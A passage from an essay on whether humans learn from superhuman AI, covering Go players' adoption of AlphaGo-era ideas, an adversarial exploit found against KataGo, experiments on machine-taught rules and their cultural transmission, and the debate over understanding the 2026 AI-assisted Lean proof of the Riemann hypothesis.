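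*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), also by Shin's group, argues that players did more than copy the programs. It examines 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, players made better decisions. They also played more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves became associated with better play. This suggests that the programs encouraged players to experiment. But a move that is new to the record of human games can still come from a program, because a player could have memorized it before the game.

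Memorizing is of limited use to a player, though. According to Beheim, there are about 94 quadrillion ways to play the first seven moves, so most games soon reach positions that neither player has studied. Corner patterns are an exception because they recur in many games. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games, rediscovered the corner patterns people had developed over thousands of years. It then replaced some of them with its own, which top players now study and use.

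Beheim's own results seem to conflict with this. He studied more than 118,000 games played since 1600 and found that AI had caused only a modest, short-lived change in opening moves. But his main measure covers the first two moves of each game, where people and programs may play alike, and the new patterns mostly develop later.

Silver also says that players now accept AlphaGo's famous 37th move as part of Go. The move approached an opposing stone from above on the fifth line from the edge, whereas teachers had always said to do this on the third or fourth. Hewitt and colleagues think nobody has understood the idea behind it. Both could be right, since players can adopt a move without knowing why it worked the first time.

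In at least one case, a player learned the idea behind a machine's strategy. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it found a way to win nearly every game. The trick is to let KataGo form a ring of stones and then slowly surround it, which KataGo doesn't defend against until it is too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the method, and in 2023 he beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. He couldn't have done this by memorizing moves, because every game was different. The idea is also easy to put into words, although no player had discovered it.

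This also shows a weakness in studies that use a program to judge people's moves. A superhuman program can be badly wrong about some positions, and a player who has learned the same mistakes will score better.

### Rules that help and rules that harm

Experiments can separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of practice, which tournament records can't do. Stephen Muggleton and colleagues gave people a made-up chemistry problem with a hidden rule that connected substances through other substances, as "grandparent" connects two people through a third. People who had only examples didn't find the rule, but a program did, and people who read the program's rule could apply it correctly to new cases. This meets Michie's standard for the highest grade of machine learning, since people learned from the machine something they had failed to learn from the data.

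However, the rule was short. When Ai, Muggleton and colleagues tried the same approach with simple two-player games, some of the machine's rules helped people, but others made them play significantly worse than people who had learned alone.

They explain the difference by two limits. People can take in only rules up to a certain complexity, and using a rule has to take less mental work than solving the problem without it. In noughts and crosses, for example, you can win in two moves by making two threats at once, because your opponent can block only one. This rule is easy to learn and saves a lot of thinking. A rule for winning in three moves has to describe a first threat, the reply it forces and the double threat that follows. A player who loses track while following it may do worse than one who just looks at the board.

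The second limit is that whether an explanation helps depends partly on what the learner could already do. Even a correct explanation may do harm when people understand every word of it, if they could have solved the problem more easily in their own way. The order of teaching also matters. In later experiments by the same group, people understood more when they learned simple ideas before the complex ones built on them.

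### Three losses before the first win

People have to pass on what they learn from a machine, or it will be lost when they stop using the machine. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could pass on such knowledge in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*. They had 1,155 people play a game in which each player made ten moves through a network and won or lost points on every move. Someone who always took the best immediate reward could earn 200 points a move, or 2,000 in total. But a player who first accepted three losses of 50 reached a part of the network where each move earned 400, for a total of 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650.

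People hate losses, and hardly anyone discovered this. A small neural network learned it within five minutes by playing thousands of practice games.

The researchers arranged the players in 30 groups, each with five generations of eight. In half the groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. Everyone in later generations chose a player from the generation before, watched that player's moves and copied them, then played new networks alone. In the 15 groups without machines, only one of the 600 players found the better strategy. In all 15 groups that started with machines, players in the second generation picked it up, and in nine of those groups players were still using it in the fifth generation.

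Copying the moves wouldn't have been enough, because nobody saw the same network twice in the test. Between 30% and 50% of the people in each later generation of these groups also described the strategy in writing when the researchers asked how they had played. The others may have used it without being able to describe it, or may never have learned it. The next generation didn't see these descriptions, so they had to work out the strategy from the moves alone, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero.

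People who learned directly from machines earned about 405 points more per network than people of the same generation in the other groups. Three generations later, the advantage had shrunk to about 229 points. A written explanation might have preserved more of it.

The researchers had also designed the game so that the strategy would be hard to find but easy to learn. This took some trial and error. In pilot experiments, people found the simplest strategies without help, and they couldn't learn or pass on those that needed long, exact sequences of moves. Brinkmann and colleagues think much of what machines discover may also be too hard for people to learn or pass on. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can. Biologists use its predictions but haven't yet gained new intuitions about proteins from them, as Go players gained new ideas from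 AlphaGo's moves.

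## Can people understand AI proofs that a computer has checked?

Mathematicians are now in much the same position as the biologists who use AlphaFold. They have a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was the most famous open problem in mathematics until November 2026, and they can rely on the theorem without knowing why it is true. They want to understand the result rather than the network that produced it. People can read a proof that Claude helped to write without looking at Claude's weights, and every step follows from earlier ones by rules that people wrote down. If people still can't understand such a proof, the likely reasons are its length and the amount of mathematics it uses.

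### Nearly 1,500 arrangements of countries

Mathematicians faced this problem long before AI could write proofs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Their plan is easy to follow. If some maps needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map. Appel and Haken showed that it would have to contain at least one of nearly 1,500 arrangements of countries. They also showed that whenever a map with one of these arrangements needs five colours, some smaller map does too. This contradicts the assumption that the first map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours. But the second step requires a separate check for each arrangement, and the checks took a computer more than a thousand hours.

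In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepts a proof that relies on a computer has changed what the word "proof" means. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a person can go through all of it and see that the conclusion follows. Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius called Simon. Simon's proofs become too long for anyone else to check, so the other Martians start accepting "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought that relying on a computer was similar, except that people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

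Even without a computer, people can write proofs too long for one person to check. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a sort of periodic table of symmetry, fills more than 10,000 pages written by about 100 mathematicians, and probably none of them has checked it all.

Formal proofs deal with much of Tymoczko's worry. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed one for the four-colour theorem, and a small, well-tested program could check every step. This left little room for doubt, but it didn't help anyone understand why four colours are enough. The mathematician William Thurston had argued in 1994 that the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof arose because people wanted to understand it, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was correct. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao quotes Thurston's standard that mathematicians succeed if their work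 "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math".

In 1993 another mathematician, Ronald Graham, said it would be very discouraging if a computer one day reported that the Riemann hypothesis was true but that nobody would be able to understand the proof.

### Seventeen million lines

The hypothesis is about prime numbers. As Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, nobody can predict the next prime from the ones before it, but mathematicians can predict how common primes are on average. A standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below a million. There are 78,498, so the formula is off by 130. Below a million million, it is off by about 38,000 out of 37.6 billion. The Riemann hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number up to which primes are counted. That square root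 is 1,000 in the first case and a million in the second.

Bernhard Riemann stated the Riemann hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the points where the zeta function equals zero. Each zero adds a wave to the error in the estimated count of primes up to *x*. The wave grows with *x* at a rate that depends on the zero's real part. If the real part is 0.6, the wave grows like *x*^0.6. The hypothesis says that all the zeros that matter here have real part exactly 1/2.

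On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a large family of related functions. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo who keeps a record of what followed, writes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof consisted of 175,187 files with about 17 million lines of Lean. Reading them at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

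Alpöge did not publish a version in ordinary mathematical language. He first said it would have been more than 250,000 pages long, but Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he later called this figure a joke and that the true length was about 60,000. Alpöge also admitted that he hadn't yet mastered much of the mathematics around the proof.

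A day later, mathematicians knew it was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they had checked that the statement was the Riemann hypothesis, the files compiled without errors, the proof ended in exactly that statement, and several independently written programs accepted every step. People needed to read only the statement, not the 17 million lines, and experts had already vetted the statement because it was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Rubinstein ran separate checks at Waterloo and got the same result.

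He also began a guide for readers, written with Claude and two other AI systems. The first version, from 21 November, had 164 pages, and the next day's had 265. The guide is a working draft and is meant to explain the proof in the style of ordinary number theory. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which it derives from 13 numbered hypotheses. It doesn't prove any of those 13 outright.

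On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a new Lean version of about 76,000 lines, along with an edition of about 300,000 lines meant for readers. By the next day the shorter version had also passed Rubinstein's checks, including a five-hour run with six checking programs. Reading the shorter version at one line a second would take less than three working days.

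Several written accounts followed. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) sets out the whole argument in nearly 700 pages without relying on the Lean files. On 2 December the mathematician Olga Holtz posted a much shorter paper, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), which derives the hypothesis from a statement about the average of a sum over certain primes. But part of that statement depends on a bound that the paper explicitly does not derive.

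### Where the square root comes from

Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, divides the argument into a hard estimate about primes and two well-understood steps that lead from that estimate to the hypothesis.

The easier steps start by supposing that some zero has real part 0.6. Its wave would make the count of primes swing by about *x*^0.6. But by the hard estimate, a certain weighted count never rises more than about *x*^0.51 above its expected value, and any exponent above 0.5 would work in place of 0.51. If *x* is 10^100, the wave is about 10^60 and the limit is about 10^51. The wave is a billion times too big, so there can't be such a zero. An upper limit is enough, because a wave that goes down must also come up. Zeros with a real part below 1/2 are impossible too, because each would have a mirror image above 1/2.

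The weighted count, however, uses only about half of the primes, selected by a rule based on an extra prime *d*. This brings in a second function, whose zeros add waves that could cancel the wave from the first. To prevent this, Liu explains, the proof uses a *d* for which the second function has no zeros in the relevant region.

The hard estimate is an elaborate version of an old trick with whole numbers. A parallelogram with one corner at (0, 0) and the two neighbouring corners at (3, 1) and (5, 2) has an area of 3 × 2 − 1 × 5 = 1. Any parallelogram whose corners all have whole-number coordinates has a whole-number area, so it is either flat or has an area of at least 1. Showing that such a parallelogram isn't flat but has an area of less than 1 therefore gives a contradiction.

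Alpöge and Claude's proof uses a similar figure with a huge number of dimensions. It builds the figure from highly symmetric functions, using a long chain of operations called theta lifts, which turn one such function into another. It then sets an upper and a lower limit on the figure's volume. The upper limit falls as the excess of primes grows, and falls faster when the chain is longer. The lower limit comes from a generalization of the fact that a positive whole number can't be smaller than 1.

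Suppose, using made-up numbers on a logarithmic scale, that the upper limit is 100 − *mR* and the lower limit is 90, where *m* is the number of links in the chain and *R* is the excess of primes divided by *x*. The upper limit can't be below the lower one, so *mR* is at most 10. With one link, *R* could be as large as 10, but with 1,000 links it can't be more than 0.01. In the real proof, the chain has about √*x* links, a length Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting. That many links limits *R* to roughly 1/√*x*, so the excess, *xR*, is at most roughly √*x*.

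So people can follow the plan of this proof, as they can follow Appel and Haken's. The hard part is showing that both limits hold and that the errors in them are small enough. In Liu's account, the final part derives the hypothesis from the estimate in about seven pages. Most of the other pages are devoted to the estimate.

### What shortening achieved

Sernau's team made the proof more than 200 times shorter in five days. Every theorem has a shortest formal proof, just as every object has a shortest exact description, but Alpöge's first version was evidently far longer than that. Alpöge himself had bet that "most is unnecessary in the end", according to Landymore.

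Shortening helped people as well as computers. Liu wrote the 700 pages by following Sernau's edition for readers, which is four times as long as the compact one. On 29 November, nine days after the announcement, Liu and a company called Axiom independently posted papers that extended the method to further functions. McBurnett (2026) notes in *After the heroes* that Axiom's result depended on three published theorems. Applying an idea to new cases is one of the better tests of understanding. But Axiom is an AI company, and Liu thanks OpenAI's Codex and Claude for help with drafting, reasoning and checking, so it is hard to tell how much of the understanding was human.

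The short accounts mostly explain the part of the proof that was already short. Rubinstein's guide proves the steps that lead from the main inequality to the hypothesis, but not the inequality itself. The gap in Holtz's derivation is in the same part of the proof. McBurnett mentions a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola, drafted by Claude, which also leaves some steps unproved and identifies them. Someone who reads all three will know how the argument fits together, but will have to accept most of the hard estimate on trust. Liu fills the gap, but in several hundred pages that few people can have read carefully by early December.

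Even a much shorter text would be hard to read. For *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador used Claude to map which areas of mathematics five formal proofs draw on. He found that the Riemann proof is spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the others, and that 29% of the links between its steps join two different fields. The comparison is rough, since a program sorted the steps and Zador isn't a mathematician, but it suggests why no single expert could read the proof right away. A specialist in theta lifts may know little about Galois representations, another of the proof's main tools, and would need to learn about them first or trust a colleague.

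However, these tools already have names and are explained in textbooks. According to Zador, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as anyone can yet tell. Schwartz suspected that machines would come to rely on concepts that no human can form, but this proof apparently combines concepts that people had already formed. The difficulty is therefore the amount of mathematics, which people can divide among themselves and work through over several years.

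### A tweet, an algorithm and an inequality

People understood some other AI results of 2026 much faster. In July, Alpöge announced that he and Claude Fable 5 had refuted the Jacobian conjecture, which dated from 1939. According to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, the whole proof fitted into one tweet.

The Jacobian conjecture was about rules that use polynomials to send each point of a space to another point. It said, roughly, that if such a rule keeps nearby points apart everywhere, it must keep all points apart. A spiral staircase seen from above shows the behaviour the conjecture ruled out. Neighbouring steps appear in different places, but each step hides the one a full turn below it. One rule is enough to refute the conjecture if it passes the standard test for keeping nearby points apart but sends two distant points to the same place, and a student can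 check both with a pencil.

Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, says that the counterexample is easy to verify but that it is much harder to see how anyone could have thought of it. Tao soon published an explanation on his blog, and disclosed that he was reporting thoughts he had obtained from an AI. Weinreich, who opposes any use of AI in mathematics, compares this to a well-known trick in chess. A novice who plays two grandmasters at once can be sure to win one game or draw both just by passing each one's moves to the other.

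The comparison is unfair to readers of Tao's post, though. The novice wouldn't know what to do if one of the grandmasters left, but a reader who understands an explanation can use it alone, whoever wrote it. If people can construct similar counterexamples after reading an AI's explanation of one, they have learned something. Whether Tao deserves credit for passing the explanation on is a separate question.

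The October refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was also easier to understand. Lance Fortnow (2026) reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The proof centered on an algorithm, which helped. Once researchers know that a fast enough algorithm exists, they can look for a simpler one or a simpler reason why the known one is fast.

A single counterexample or algorithm can settle a question, but no single example could prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is about infinitely many zeros. People have also understood more general AI proofs about these zeros. In the summer, Claude produced a proof that more than two-thirds of them have real part 1/2. Lamzouri (2026), in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, calls the proof technically intricate and says its main mechanism isn't immediately transparent. Claude's proof represented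 the problem with large tables of numbers. Lamzouri found that a single inequality could replace all of these tables, and that most of the rest followed from a known theorem about the spacing of the zeros. The new proof is shorter and conceptually simpler, and it gives the same percentages.

On 30 September OpenAI released a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8, a weaker result than the full Riemann hypothesis. Less than three weeks later, Quanta Magazine reported that human experts had worked through it, unlike other recent AI proofs. At least one person soon proved a result of the same kind using a different method. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026) says its author had the idea, an OpenAI model wrote the first proof, and the author then improved it.

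Lamzouri could simplify Claude's argument because a theorem experts already knew could replace most of it. Mathematicians may be able to simplify the proof of the full hypothesis in a similar way, but it is much longer. The four-colour theorem is a less encouraging precedent. About 20 years after the first proof, another team cut the list of arrangements to 633 but still needed a computer to check them.

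### Is it a proof if nobody understands it?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede say they think mathematicians should expect more from a proof than that it passes a formal check. They point out that mathematicians have traditionally been able to understand the ideas in a proof, explain them to one another and use them to build further mathematics. A proof also gave them a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. In practice they often trusted their colleagues, but in principle they could check the proof themselves.

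Someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because six programs approved the proof is relying on those programs, much as Tymoczko's Martians relied on Simon. The programs' approval is far better evidence than Simon's word, and it will satisfy people who ask only for a reliable process. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that it gives mathematicians none of the ideas they usually take from a proof.

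A readable argument doesn't guarantee the truth either. In November Alessandro Masullo published a rival proof of 940 pages, written without AI. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. So for a few days, the only one of the two proofs that mathematicians could trust was Alpöge's, which they couldn't read. It seems better to say that a proof can both establish a result and explain it, and that Alpöge's had done only the first, than to deny that it was a proof.

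That is close to Tao's view. He divides solving a problem into five stages. Someone has to generate a proof, verify it and write it up clearly. Other mathematicians then have to digest and accept it. Finally, the result enters the textbooks with its most natural proof, "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao thinks the last stage is the slowest and most valuable, and the one AI can speed up least. In August he warned that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. Three months later they had one, generated and verified in about a day.

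The third stage has its own dangers when AI does the writing. Tao finds that AI often explains trivial steps at length and new ones too briefly. Even a very polished text can be hard to learn from, because it makes the difficult steps look as easy as the routine ones. People tend to slow down or apologize when they write about steps they struggled with, which shows readers where to pay attention. As a young man, Tao covered a paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers. Nobody struggled this way over most of the hard estimate, so its written versions may lack these signs of difficulty.

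Tao suggests that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and that a proof nobody can properly explain is incomplete even if a computer has formally checked it. By that standard, the proof was incomplete when Alpöge released it.

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who has done much to promote Lean, said soon after the announcement, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." McBurnett quotes the remark from a news report of 24 November, the day before Sernau's version appeared. Since then people have learned part of the reason, including why a chain of √*x* links gives an error of about √*x*.

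The outline still leaves a lot out. If the chain had *x*^0.6 links instead, the same reasoning would limit the error to about *x*^0.4. But mathematicians have long known that the error reaches about √*x* again and again, because there are zeros with real part 1/2. So some step must fail when the chain gets longer than √*x*. Someone who understood the proof could say which step fails and why, but a reader who knows only the outline can't.

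Alpöge expects short arguments to follow fairly quickly. According to McBurnett, Alpöge thinks that mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and that when something is really hard, they have set the problem up badly. Feynman had the same attitude to electron spin, that if experts can't make something simple, they haven't understood it yet. Sernau's five days of work support Alpöge on length. But only people can find out whether they understand a shorter proof better, and that takes them much longer than it takes a computer to confirm that the proof is shorter.

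To find out whether people understand a proof, Weinreich proposes that anyone who can show an authoritative understanding of a work, the kind now expected of its author, could become a co-owner of it, even years after publication. Journals would decide how to test that understanding. The process would be slow, since explaining one full paper to a properly sceptical audience often takes an entire graduate course, and Liu's 700 pages would presumably take several.
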